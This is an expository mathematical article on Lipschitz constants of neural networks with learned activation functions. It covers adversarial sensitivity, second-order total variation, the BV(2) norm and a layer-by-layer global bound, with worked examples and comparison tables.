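# Lipschitz Bounds for Neural Networks with Learned Activations: Input Sensitivity, Robustness and Generalisation

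## Input sensitivity and the Lipschitz constant

A neural network is a function whose adjustable numbers, the weights, come from training on examples. An image classifier, for instance, takes the pixel values of a picture, returns one score per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. The network's input sensitivity is how far those scores can move when the input moves a little. The usual measure is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number $L$ such that the output never moves more than $L$ times as far as the input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz first wrote down an inequality of this type in 1864, in a study of Fourier series.

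The Lipschitz constant depends on the weights and the activation functions, the scalar curves that make a network nonlinear. Engineers mostly pick an activation from a short list and keep it fixed. Some networks instead learn the shape of the curve together with the weights, which can remove a limit on sensitivity that fixed activations provide automatically.

### Networks, distances and the constant

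A feed-forward network alternates two operations. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix and then applies a scalar function to every entry of the result. With $L$ layers, and much as Aziznejad, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Networks with Trainable Activations and Controlled Lipschitz Constant*, write it, the network is

$$f = \sigma_L \circ W_L \circ \cdots \circ \sigma_1 \circ W_1 ,$$

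where $W_l$ is the matrix of layer $l$ and $\sigma_l$ its set of activations. One row $w$ of a matrix plus one activation $\sigma$ makes a neuron, whose output is $\sigma(w^\top x)$. Most networks also add a constant to the weighted sum, the bias. It drops out when one subtracts two outputs of the same linear layer, so it adds nothing to that layer's Lipschitz constant. The most familiar activation is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\max(x,0)$.

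Measuring distance requires choosing a norm. The $\ell_p$ norm of a vector $z$ is $(\sum_i |z_i|^p)^{1/p}$, and for $p=\infty$ it is the largest $|z_i|$. If each of the 784 pixels in a 28-by-28 MNIST image of a handwritten digit changes by 0.1, the image moves 0.1 in $\ell_\infty$, 2.8 in the Euclidean norm $\ell_2$ and 78.4 in $\ell_1$. A sensitivity figure therefore means very little unless its norm is stated. Distances below are Euclidean unless stated otherwise.

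Formally, $L$ is the smallest number for which

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\| \le L\,\|x-y\|$$

holds for all inputs $x$ and $y$. Any proven upper limit on $L$ is a Lipschitz bound. A global bound covers every pair of inputs, a local one only inputs near a given point, and the difference can be total. The function $x^2$ has no finite global constant, since its slope grows forever, yet on the interval from −1 to 1 its constant is 2. Self-attention, the operation at the centre of today's language models, is in the same position: Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, review several finite local bounds for it and note that no global one exists. Feed-forward networks built from standard linear layers and activations do have a finite global constant. The difficulty is knowing its value.

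The Lipschitz constant of a scalar activation is the steepest slope on its curve. It is 1 for ReLU, 1/4 for the S-shaped sigmoid, and about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Luo and colleagues correct earlier literature that listed the sigmoid's constant as 1.

The Lipschitz constant of a linear map is the largest factor by which its matrix can stretch a vector. In Euclidean distance, this is the spectral norm, the largest singular value. The diagonal matrix with entries 2 and ½ doubles vectors along the first axis and halves them along the second, so its spectral norm is 2 even though it shrinks some vectors. In $\ell_\infty$, the constant is the largest sum of absolute values along a row.

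What joins these pieces is the composition rule. If $f$ has constant $L_f$ and $g$ has constant $L_g$, then

$$\|g(f(x))-g(f(y))\| \le L_g\|f(x)-f(y)\| \le L_g L_f\|x-y\| ,$$

so constants multiply. Going through a network layer by layer gives the layer-product bound,

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \le \prod_{l} \mathrm{Lip}(\sigma_l)\,\|W_l\|_2 .$$

With ReLUs, every activation factor is 1, so the bound reduces to the product of the matrix norms. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) states the bound in this form.

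The product is only an upper bound, so it can exceed the true constant. For example, the diagonal matrix above, (2, ½), can be followed by its mirror image, (½, 2). Each has norm 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The product combines the worst case of each layer even when no single input meets them all. *Parseval Networks* (2017), a paper on training layers whose norm stays near 1, notes that a network's constant can grow exponentially with its number of layers. Ten layers of norm 2, for instance, allow a factor of 1,024.

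### A linear classifier by hand

Sensitivity matters for a prediction only relative to the score, as a linear classifier shows. Let $f(x)=w^\top x+b$, where the sign of $f(x)$ determines the predicted class and the line $f(x)=0$ is the decision boundary. Take $w=(3,4)$, $b=-5$ and the input $x_0=(3,4)$.

The score is $9+16-5=20$. The Lipschitz constant of $f$ is the length of $w$, which is 5, so each unit of movement can lower the score by at most 5. Reaching zero takes a distance of at least $20/5=4$. And 4 is enough, because a step straight against $w$ lowers the score at exactly the maximum rate. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the general formulas:

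$$\text{distance}=\frac{|f(x_0)|}{\|w\|_2}, \qquad r_*=-\frac{f(x_0)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w .$$

Here the smallest label-changing step $r_*$ is $(-2.4,-3.2)$. It ends at $(0.6, 0.8)$, where the score is indeed zero.

Multiplying $w$ and $b$ by ten raises the score to 200, which makes the classifier look ten times as confident. But it also raises the Lipschitz constant to 50, and the boundary does not move. Likewise, shrinking the Lipschitz constant achieves nothing if the scores shrink in proportion.

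The distance also depends on the norm. If the perturbation is measured by its largest change to any coordinate (the $\ell_\infty$ distance), the denominator becomes $\|w\|_1=7$ and the distance is $20/7$, about 2.9. With more than two classes, one divides the score gap to each rival class by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors and takes the smallest result.

In a deep network the boundary is curved and no such formula exists. Dividing the margin, the gap between the top two scores, by a suitable multiple of a Lipschitz bound still gives a certified radius, a distance within which the prediction provably stays the same. DeepFool, the algorithm in the paper of that name, instead finds an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. It replaces the network by its tangent at the current point, takes the linear step above, and repeats until the label changes. The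 length of the resulting perturbation is an upper limit because the perturbation changes the label. For GoogLeNet, an image classifier, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found perturbations averaging 0.19% of the norm of the image.

### Worst-case perturbations and ordinary noise

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, on purpose, to change a network's prediction. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest perturbation $r$ that makes a network assign a chosen wrong label to the image $x+r$, while keeping every pixel within its legal range. The exact problem is hard, so they approximated the solution with a numerical optimiser. This method found adversarial examples for every sample they tried, in all the networks they studied. In one set of photographs, changes too small to see made AlexNet,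 a well-known image classifier of the time, label every picture "ostrich".

They also compared adversarial changes with random noise. For a small MNIST network with two hidden layers, adversarial changes with a root mean square size of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, produced 100% error on the training images. Larger Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, produced no errors, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 produced 5% error. In a further illustration, they raised the standard deviation to 1, which made the digits hardly readable to a person, and about half the predictions were still correct. Testing with noise alone would therefore have made these networks appear robust.

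The linear classifier explains most of why random noise does less harm than a worst-case perturbation of the same length. Only movement along $w$ changes the score. A random perturbation in $d$ dimensions spreads its length over all of them, so its component along $w$ is typically about $1/\sqrt d$ of its length. Random noise therefore has to be about $\sqrt d$ times as long as the worst-case perturbation to change the score by the same amount. For a 784-pixel image, that is a factor of 28.

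Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove this scaling for linear classifiers with any number of classes, and extend it to nonlinear ones whose decision boundary does not curve too sharply. The scaling holds with high probability and up to constants. For a single random direction those constants spread widely, so $\sqrt d$ is a rough guide. In a worked example from *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), with $d=2500$ and hence $\sqrt d=50$, a linear classifier tolerated random noise at least 15 times as large as the adversarial perturbation that changed its prediction.

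Fawzi and colleagues also treat a mixture of the two regimes, in which an adversary picks the worst direction within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions. The factor falls to $\sqrt{d/m}$. With control over a random 1% of the dimensions, the adversary needs a perturbation only ten times the true minimum, which may still be invisible on a large image.

A Lipschitz constant limits a network's worst-case behaviour, while a noise test measures how it typically behaves. Terms such as "attack" can mislead because, as Brau and colleagues observe, nothing in the mathematics requires intent. An adversarial example is the most damaging disturbance of a given size, whatever its origin.

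Szegedy and colleagues linked adversarial examples to the Lipschitz constant in the same work that introduced the term "adversarial examples". They treated the network as a sequence of layers, bounded how much each layer could amplify a change in its input, and multiplied the bounds. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) credits them with the first upper bound on a neural network's Lipschitz constant. For AlexNet, the bounds on individual layers ranged from 2.75 to 11. Even if all eight layers with weights had the smallest of these bounds, the product would exceed 3,000.

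Large Lipschitz bounds were an early and partial explanation for adversarial examples. A large bound allows adversarial examples but doesn't prove that any exist, since the true constant may be far lower. If the bound is small enough relative to the classification margin, it does rule them out.

### When the activation is learned too

All of the above treats the activation as fixed. The simplest way to let training adjust it is the parametric ReLU, or PReLU, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, introduced:

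$$\sigma(x)=\max(0,x)+a\,\min(0,x).$$

A parametric ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a slope $a$, which is trained by gradient descent like any weight. With $a=0$ it is the ordinary ReLU. On a 14-layer ImageNet classifier, replacing ReLU with a version that learns a separate $a$ for each channel cut the top-1 error from 33.82% to 32.64%. Sharing one $a$ across each layer gave 32.71% and added only 13 parameters to the whole network. The average slopes ranged from about 0.6 in the first layer to below 0.1 near the end, so the early layers kept much of the negative signal that a ReLU would set to zero.

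The Lipschitz constant of a PReLU is the larger of 1 and $|a|$. He and colleagues put no limit on $a$ and exempted it from weight decay, the usual penalty on large parameters, because the penalty would have pulled the PReLU back towards the plain ReLU. The learned values still rarely exceeded 1 in magnitude. He and colleagues thus observed low sensitivity in their networks, but the design did not require it.

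Aziznejad and colleagues call learning this one slope the "minimal attempt". A spline goes much further. It is a curve made of polynomial pieces that join at points called knots, and a linear spline, the piecewise-linear kind, is a sum of shifted ReLUs plus a straight line:

$$\sigma(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tau_k)+b_1x+b_2 .$$

Training can choose the heights $a_k$, the knots $\tau_k$ and the line. Given enough knots, such a function can approximate any continuous curve on a bounded interval. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks drop the fixed activation and put a learnable spline on every connection between neurons. *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks as Implicit Regularizers* (2026) uses one to classify stars, with layers of 6, 24, 12 and 3 units and therefore 468 connections, each with its own curve.

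The slope at a point $x$ is $b_1$ plus the sum of all the $a_k$ whose knots lie to the left of $x$, and the formula places no limit on that sum. Bounding the curve's height does not bound its slope. For example, a curve with $k$ evenly spaced knots on the interval from 0 to 1 that alternates between −1 and 1 from each knot to the next has a slope of magnitude about $2k$, which is 20 with ten knots and 200 with a hundred. *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Regression Estimators* (2025) imposes a separate cap on the slope in a statistical proof, because without it a spline with $k$ knots and bounded coefficients could have a Lipschitz constant of order $k$.

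The composition rule multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the layers. The factor $\mathrm{Lip}(\sigma_l)$ for a layer is the steepest slope among all its neurons' activations, so a single steep activation is enough to raise it. Three layers with a factor of 20 each contribute 8,000 to the layer-product bound. Large weights also raise the bound, but the spectral norm of a weight matrix is easy to compute and limit. A free activation can make the network highly sensitive too, and no restriction on the weights prevents this.

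The training data also do not reliably prevent steep curves. The main argument of *Controlled Learning of Pointwise Nonlinearities in Neural-Network-Like Architectures* (2024) relies on the fact that the data term of the loss depends on an activation only through its values at the finitely many points to which the training inputs are mapped. Between those points, the curve can take any shape without changing the fit.

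Returning to the ReLU would avoid these problems, since its slope never exceeds 1. But in *Improving Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks by Learning Activation Functions*, Ducotterd, Goujon and colleagues (2022) point out that ReLU networks perform poorly when the whole network must respect a tight Lipschitz limit. They learn splines with slope at most 1 instead. Aziznejad and colleagues penalise an upper bound on the steepest slope rather than setting a fixed cap. This bound is the activation's second-order total variation, which is the total amount its slope changes along the line, plus the absolute values of the activation at 0 and at 1.

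## Activations whose slope changes by a bounded amount

If we know an activation's slope at one point and a limit on the slope's total change, we can bound the slope everywhere. The penalty of Aziznejad and colleagues uses this fact. Its main part is the second-order total variation, or TV(2), which is easiest to define for linear splines.

### Adding up the changes of slope

At each knot $\tau_k$, the slope of a linear spline jumps by the coefficient $a_k$ of the corresponding ReLU. TV(2) is the sum of the sizes of these jumps:

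$$\mathrm{TV}^{(2)}(\sigma)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}|a_k| .$$

Take a curve with slope −½ up to $x=-1$, slope 1 from there to $x=2$, and slope 0 afterwards. Its jumps are 1.5 and −1, so its TV(2) is 2.5. The ReLU has a single jump from 0 to 1 and a TV(2) of 1. The absolute value, whose slope jumps from −1 to 1, has a TV(2) of 2. Moving the knots along the line changes nothing, and an upward bend never cancels a downward one. (Because the formula adds absolute values of coefficients, penalising TV(2) in training also tends to leave few knots.)

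In a smooth function the slope changes continuously, at the rate $\sigma''(x)$, and the sum becomes an integral:

$$\mathrm{TV}^{(2)}(\sigma)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}|\sigma''(x)|\,dx .$$

You can usually find TV(2) without integrating, by following the slope from left to right and adding up its rises and falls. The slope of tanh, an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1, climbs from 0 to 1 and returns to 0, so its TV(2) is 2. The slope of GELU dips from 0 to about −0.13, climbs to 1.13 and settles at 1, so its TV(2) is about 1.52. Squeezing a curve horizontally by a factor $s$ multiplies both its slopes and its TV(2) by $s$, so $\tanh(10x)$ has a TV(2) of 20. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2026) uses a similar scale of penalties in a theory of deep networks, where the penalty for the shape $\sigma(sx)$ is $s$, which is roughly its Lipschitz constant.

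The integral gives the wrong answer for the ReLU. Its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the knot, where it does not exist, so the integral comes to 0 instead of 1. A general definition has to count corners as well as smooth bends. It does so by integrating $\sigma$ against smooth test functions $\varphi$ that vanish outside a bounded interval, and by putting both derivatives on $\varphi$:

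$$\mathrm{TV}^{(2)}(\sigma)=\sup_{|\varphi|\le 1}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\sigma(x)\,\varphi''(x)\,dx .$$

For the ReLU, integrating by parts twice turns the integral into $\varphi(0)$. Its largest possible value is 1, as it should be.

This kind of second derivative is called distributional. For the ReLU, it is a Dirac impulse, which is a unit of mass concentrated at 0, and for a spline it is a row of impulses with masses $a_k$ at the knots. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) defines a function as having bounded second-order total variation if its second derivative is a finite measure, and defines TV(2) as the total-variation norm of that measure, written $\|\sigma''\|_{\mathcal M}$. This norm is the total mass, with negative mass counted as positive.

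### Why straight lines need a separate term

TV(2) alone does not limit the slope, because the spline formula contains the jumps $a_k$ but not the coefficient $b_1$ of the straight line. For example, $\sigma(x)=1000x$ has a TV(2) of zero, since its slope never changes, but its Lipschitz constant is 1,000.

Unser (2018), in *A representer theorem for deep neural networks*, proposed TV(2) as a penalty for learned activations. He wanted the penalty to be zero for straight lines, so that a neuron could pass on or rescale its input without penalty and the network could still perform an ordinary linear regression. He rejected an older penalty, the integral of the squared slope, partly because it is infinite for the identity function $\sigma(x)=x$. He also fixed the length of every neuron's weight vector at 1, to stop scale from moving between the weights and the activations. But a straight-line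 activation still has zero penalty however steep it is, so the penalty does not bound the network's sensitivity.

The other part of the penalty that Aziznejad and colleagues use, the absolute values at 0 and 1, closes the gap:

$$\|\sigma\|_{\mathrm{BV}^{(2)}}=\mathrm{TV}^{(2)}(\sigma)+|\sigma(0)|+|\sigma(1)| .$$

This is the BV(2) norm. Two values determine a straight line, so the zero function is the only line whose norm is zero, and $1000x$ now has norm 1,000. The functions with finite norm form the space BV(2). They are exactly the functions with finite TV(2), because the two added terms are always finite.

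The choice of 0 and 1 is a convention, and other versions of the norm exist. Unser's version includes the term $\sqrt{\sigma(0)^2 + (\sigma(1)-\sigma(0))^2}$. *Controlled Learning of Pointwise Nonlinearities in Neural-Network-Like Architectures* replaces the point values with averages weighted by a bell curve around 0. All of these norms define the same space, but their values for a given activation differ.

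### From total change to steepest slope

The central property of the space is Proposition 1 of Aziznejad and colleagues: every function in BV(2) is Lipschitz, with a constant no larger than its norm. Their proof passes through a tighter bound on the way:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(\sigma)\;\le\;|\sigma(1)-\sigma(0)|+\mathrm{TV}^{(2)}(\sigma)\;\le\;\|\sigma\|_{\mathrm{BV}^{(2)}} .$$

The intuition is short. The difference $\sigma(1)-\sigma(0)$ is the average slope between 0 and 1, and the slope anywhere else can differ from this average by at most the total change. To make the argument exact for curves with corners, the proof rebuilds $\sigma$ from its second derivative $u=\sigma''$:

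$$\sigma(x)=\sigma(0)+\bigl(\sigma(1)-\sigma(0)\bigr)x+\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}h(x,y)\,u(y)\,dy ,$$

$$h(x,y)=(x-y)_+-(1-x)(-y)_+-x(1-y)_+ ,$$

where $z_+$ stands for $\max(z,0)$. If $u$ contains impulses, the integral includes a sum over them.

We can check the formula by treating $h$ as a function of $x$ with $y$ fixed. The first term bends once, at $x=y$, where its slope rises by 1, and the other two terms are straight lines. The integral therefore has second derivative $u$, the same as $\sigma$, so it differs from $\sigma$ only by a straight line. For every $y$, $h=0$ at $x=0$ and $x=1$, so both sides of the formula agree at these two points. Their difference is a straight line that is zero at both points, so the two sides are equal everywhere.

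The next step is the slope of $h$ in $x$. To the left of $y$ it is $(-y)_+-(1-y)_+$, and to the right it is 1 more than that. There are three cases:

- For $y\le 0$, the slope is −1 on the left and 0 on the right.
- For $0<y<1$, it is $-(1-y)$ on the left and $y$ on the right.
- For $y\ge 1$, it is 0 on the left and 1 on the right.

In no case does its size exceed 1, so $|h(x_1,y)-h(x_2,y)|\le|x_1-x_2|$ whatever $y$ is. Writing the formula at two points and subtracting now gives

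$$|\sigma(x_1)-\sigma(x_2)|\le|\sigma(1)-\sigma(0)|\,|x_1-x_2|+\int|h(x_1,y)-h(x_2,y)|\,|u(y)|\,dy$$

$$\le\Bigl(|\sigma(1)-\sigma(0)|+\mathrm{TV}^{(2)}(\sigma)\Bigr)|x_1-x_2| ,$$

because the integral of $|u|$ is TV(2). That is the tighter bound. Since $|\sigma(1)-\sigma(0)|$ is at most $|\sigma(0)|+|\sigma(1)|$, the BV(2) norm is a bound as well.

The intuition works equally well with the average slope between any other two points. Aziznejad, Debarre and Unser (2021), in *Sparsest Univariate Learning Models Under Lipschitz Constraint*, use the smallest such average, ignoring signs:

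$$\mathrm{Lip}(\sigma)\le\mathrm{TV}^{(2)}(\sigma)+\inf_{x_1\ne x_2}\frac{|\sigma(x_1)-\sigma(x_2)|}{|x_1-x_2|} .$$

They prove that the two sides are equal exactly when $\sigma$ is monotone and either convex or concave. The ReLU meets this condition, so the bound gives its true Lipschitz constant of 1.

### How far the norm exceeds the slope

The table lists the steepest slope of some activations and the quantities used in the proof. The soft-threshold function is zero between −½ and ½ and moves every other input towards zero by ½. Aziznejad and colleagues give the norms of the absolute value and the soft-threshold, and the other entries follow from the definitions.

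| Activation | Steepest slope | TV(2) | TV(2) + $\lvert\sigma(1)-\sigma(0)\rvert$ | BV(2) norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Absolute value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Soft-threshold | 1 | 2 | 5/2 | 5/2 |
| tanh | 1 | 2 | 2.76 | 2.76 |
| Sigmoid | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.73 |
| GELU | 1.13 | 1.52 | 2.36 | 2.36 |
| ReLU(x + 10) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 22 |

The norm equals the steepest slope only for the identity. In every other row the smallest average slope is zero, so the 2021 bound equals the value in the TV(2) column. That bound is still twice the steepest slope for the absolute value, the soft-threshold, tanh and the sigmoid.

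Part of the excess comes from TV(2) adding up every rise and fall in a curve's slope. The slope of tanh rises by 1 and then falls by 1, so its TV(2) is 2, although the slope never exceeds 1. The gap widens with more oscillation. A zigzag that alternates between slopes 1 and −1 at 20 corners has a TV(2) of 40 and a Lipschitz constant of 1. For this reason, Aziznejad, Debarre and Unser call the guarantee from the 2020 work too conservative, and Ducotterd and colleagues call its bound on the activations loose.

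The bound in the last row of the table is loose for a different reason. The network formula of Aziznejad and colleagues has no separate bias, so a neuron that adds 10 before applying a ReLU has the activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+10)$. This is a ReLU shifted ten units to the left, with one bend and a steepest slope of 1. Its values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 11, so its norm is $1+10+11=22$. In general, a bias $b\ge 0$ gives a norm of $2+2b$. The tighter bound from the middle of the proof stays at 2, because the bias cancels in the difference $\sigma(1)-\sigma(0)$.

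With a bias of −10, by contrast, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-10)$ is zero at both 0 and 1, so its norm is 1, which is exactly its steepest slope. Unlike sensitivity, the norm depends on which part of the curve lies over 0 and 1. Unser's version of the norm only halves the overestimate, giving about 11 for the bias of +10.

The excess multiplies across successive layers. For three such neurons in a row, each with a weight of 1 and a bias of +10, the norm gives a combined bound of $22^3=10{,}648$ and the tighter expression gives 8, while the true constant is 1. The tighter expression is therefore the better choice when only a Lipschitz bound for a finished network is needed. Aziznejad and colleagues use the full norm to prove that the training problem has a solution. Their proof needs $\sigma(0)$ and $\sigma(1)$ to stay within fixed limits, and a penalty on the difference alone would let both become unbounded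 while their difference stayed small.

### What the space leaves out

The slope of a function in BV(2) changes by a finite total amount, so it must approach a fixed value on the far left and on the far right. BV(2) includes the ReLU, leaky ReLU (a ReLU with a small fixed slope for negative inputs), GELU, SiLU (the input multiplied by its sigmoid) and tanh, all of which Nakhleh and Nowak treat. They also treat powers of the ReLU such as $\max(x,0)^2$, which are not in BV(2). Excluding these powers matters little here, because their slope grows without limit and they have no finite Lipschitz constant.

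The space also excludes some functions with a finite Lipschitz constant. The slope of $\sin(x)$ never exceeds 1, but it oscillates between 1 and −1 forever and adds 4 to TV(2) in each period, so TV(2) is infinite. A curve that follows the sine for only ten periods and then continues as a straight line has a TV(2) of about 40, so it belongs to BV(2).

Aziznejad and colleagues give the example of a function that equals $x\sin(\log x)$ for positive $x$ and zero elsewhere. Its TV(2) is infinite even if its tails are straightened. For positive $x$ its slope is $\sin(\log x)+\cos(\log x)$, which stays between $-\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt2$, so its Lipschitz constant is $\sqrt2$. But the slope oscillates infinitely often as $x$ approaches 0. Each time $x$ shrinks by a factor of $e^{2\pi}$, or about 535, the slope completes a cycle and adds about 5.7 to TV(2). The function also has no right derivative at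 0, because the average slope between 0 and a small $h$ is $\sin(\log h)$, which keeps moving between −1 and 1 as $h$ shrinks.

Proposition 2 of the same paper rules this out within BV(2) by showing that the left and right derivatives exist and are finite at every point. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that the average slope between a point and its neighbours to the right kept rising above some number $C_1$ and falling below a smaller number $C_2$, however close the neighbours were. One could then choose a sequence of neighbours approaching the point such that the average slope between successive neighbours is alternately above $C_1$ and below $C_2$. Each alternation adds at least $C_1-C_2$ to TV(2), so TV(2) would be infinite, but it is finite for every function in BV(2).

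Convex functions give a shorter proof that $\sigma$ has a left and a right derivative at every point. We can write $\sigma$ as the difference of two convex functions, one collecting its upward bends and the other its downward bends. Every convex function has a left and a right derivative at every point, a standard fact that *Aspects of Stochastic Integration with Respect to Processes of Unbounded p-variation* (2014) also uses, so the difference does too. $\sigma$ can still have corners, but the bound on TV(2) limits them. For example, a curve with a TV(2) of 2 can have at most 20 corners where the slope jumps by 0.1 or more.

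One-sided derivatives matter for training. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute the gradient, multiplies slopes along the path from each weight to the output, including the slope of each activation at the value its neuron received. At a corner, a program can use the slope on either side, such as 0 or 1 for a ReLU at 0. But $x\sin(\log x)$ has no right-hand slope at 0.

Aziznejad and colleagues call one-sided derivatives the minimum requirement for this kind of training. *Controlled Learning of Pointwise Nonlinearities in Neural-Network-Like Architectures* gives a weaker prerequisite, differentiability almost everywhere, which every Lipschitz function satisfies. The weaker condition is enough if neurons almost never receive an input at which the activation has no derivative. But 0 is a common input. For example, in a network without separate biases, a completely black image patch gives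 every first-layer neuron that processes it an input of exactly 0.

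## The global bound, layer by layer

Theorem 1 of Aziznejad and colleagues bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole network in terms of the size of its weights and the BV(2) norms of its activations. It covers every fully connected feed-forward network whose activations lie in BV(2), even if each neuron has a different activation. The bound holds for any $\ell_p$ distance, as long as input and output use the same $p$.

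Let $w_{n,l}$ be the weight vector of neuron $n$ in layer $l$, which is row $n$ of the matrix $W_l$, and let $\sigma_{n,l}$ be its activation. The theorem states that $\|f(x)-f(y)\|_p\le C\,\|x-y\|_p$ for all inputs, with

$$C=\prod_{l}\;\Bigl(\max_n\|w_{n,l}\|_q\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_n\|\sigma_{n,l}\|_{\mathrm{BV}^{(2)}}^{\,p}\Bigr)^{1/p}.$$

The exponent $q$ satisfies $1/p+1/q=1$, so it is 2 for Euclidean distance, $\infty$ for $\ell_1$ and 1 for $\ell_\infty$. When $p=\infty$, the sum over the activations becomes the largest norm in the layer.

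### From one neuron to the whole network

The proof starts with a single neuron. Its activation has a Lipschitz constant of at most its BV(2) norm, so

$$|\sigma(w^\top x)-\sigma(w^\top y)|\;\le\;\|\sigma\|_{\mathrm{BV}^{(2)}}\,|w^\top(x-y)|\;\le\;\|\sigma\|_{\mathrm{BV}^{(2)}}\,\|w\|_q\,\|x-y\|_p .$$

The second step is Hölder's inequality, which bounds a weighted sum using only the norms of the two vectors. For $p=2$ it is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

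To bound a whole layer, we replace $\|w\|_q$ in the bound for a single neuron by the largest such norm in the layer, raise both sides to the power $p$, sum over all neurons and take the $p$-th root. The left side is then the distance between the layer's outputs at $x$ and $y$, and the right side is $\|x-y\|_p$ times the layer's factor in $C$. By the composition rule, we then multiply the factors of successive layers, which completes the proof.

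Aziznejad and Unser proved the first version of the theorem in *Deep Spline Networks with Control of Lipschitz Regularity* (2019), only for inputs and outputs measured in $\ell_1$. They scale every weight vector so that its largest entry is 1 in absolute value. The bound is then the product over layers of the summed activation norms, with no weight terms. Their norm uses $|\sigma(1)-\sigma(0)|$ instead of $|\sigma(1)|$, which are equal when $\sigma(0)=0$.

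For Euclidean distance there is a second bound, Proposition 3 of the 2020 paper. It uses the Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$, the square root of the sum of all squared weights:

$$C_E=\prod_l\;\|W_l\|_F\,\sum_n\|\sigma_{n,l}\|_{\mathrm{BV}^{(2)}} .$$

The argument for a single neuron is the same as before. The Euclidean length of a vector is at most the sum of the absolute values of its entries. So, writing $\beta_n$ for the BV(2) norm of the $n$-th activation, a layer's output moves at most $\sum_n\beta_n\|w_n\|_2$ times as far as its input. Cauchy–Schwarz then gives

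$$\sum_n\beta_n\|w_n\|_2\;\le\;\Bigl(\sum_n\beta_n^2\Bigr)^{1/2}\|W\|_F\;\le\;\Bigl(\sum_n\beta_n\Bigr)\|W\|_F .$$

The middle expression is already a valid bound for the layer and is the tighter $\ell_2$ variant that Aziznejad and colleagues mention in their Remark 1. The last step loosens it by a factor of up to $\sqrt N$ in a layer of $N$ neurons.

Neither Euclidean alternative can give a smaller bound than Theorem 1 with $p=2$, because the norm of a matrix's longest row never exceeds its Frobenius norm. Aziznejad and colleagues still base their training method on the loosest of the three bounds. The squared Frobenius norm is the usual weight-decay penalty, and the plain sum of activation norms tends to set many spline coefficients to zero. They compared the plain sum with the $\ell_2$ version on a network with ten hidden neurons that classified points as inside or outside a circle. The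 plain sum left 66 parameters and the $\ell_2$ version 89, with nearly equal performance (98.61% and 98.39%).

### A network small enough to check

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons with absolute-value activations, and one output with the identity as its activation. Its weights are

$$W_1=\frac1{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\frac1{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

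The output is

$$f(x)=\tfrac12\bigl(|x_1+x_2|+|x_1-x_2|\bigr)=\max(|x_1|,|x_2|) .$$

For example, the formula gives $\tfrac12(2+8)=5$ for the input $(3,-5)$. The true Lipschitz constant is 1. A step changes each coordinate by at most the step's length, so the larger of the two absolute values also changes by at most that length. A step from $(1,0)$ to $(2,0)$ changes the output by exactly the step's length, so the constant can't be smaller than 1.

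Theorem 1 with $p=2$ uses the row lengths and the activation norms. Every row of both matrices has length 1. The absolute value has a BV(2) norm of 3, so the hidden layer contributes $\sqrt{3^2+3^2}=3\sqrt2$. The identity has norm 1, so the output layer contributes 1. The bound is $3\sqrt2\approx4.24$.

The Frobenius norm of $W_1$ is $\sqrt2$, which raises the $\ell_2$ variant to $\sqrt2\cdot3\sqrt2=6$. Proposition 3 adds the two activation norms directly and gives $\sqrt2\cdot6=6\sqrt2\approx8.49$. All three bounds are correct, but the last would give a certified radius less than an eighth of what the true constant allows.

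### Where the excess comes from

Part of the gap comes from using the absolute value's BV(2) norm of 3 instead of its steepest slope of 1, which alone triples every bound above. The sharper one-neuron bound of Aziznejad, Debarre and Unser is 2 for the absolute value, and using it would lower the Theorem 1 bound from 4.24 to 2.83.

A further factor of $\sqrt2$ comes from treating the rows of the matrix one at a time. A step in the direction $(1,1)$ moves the input of the first hidden neuron by the full length of the step and leaves the second unchanged, while a step in the direction $(1,-1)$ does the reverse. The theorem adds the two worst cases, although no single step produces both. The spectral norm measures the joint effect of the rows, and for $W_1$ it is 1 because the matrix only rotates and reflects the plane.

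In a layer of $N$ neurons with equal activation norms, this loss is a factor between 1 and $\sqrt N$. It is 1 if all the rows are identical, because the same step is then the worst case for every neuron. It reaches $\sqrt N$ if the rows are orthogonal and equally long. Orthogonal weights are often used to keep a network's sensitivity low, so the theorem is loosest for some of the networks with the best-controlled weights.

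The third source of excess is multiplying worst cases across layers, which the layer-product bound also does. For the small network, this adds no excess in Euclidean distance, since the layer-product bound with true slopes and spectral norms is 1. In $\ell_\infty$ it adds a factor of 2. The table splits the bound of Theorem 1 into the three factors for three distances. The true constant is 1 in all three distances.

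| Distance | BV(2) norm instead of slope | Rows treated separately | Worst cases multiplied | Theorem 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| $\ell_2$ | 3 | $\sqrt2$ | 1 | 4.24 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

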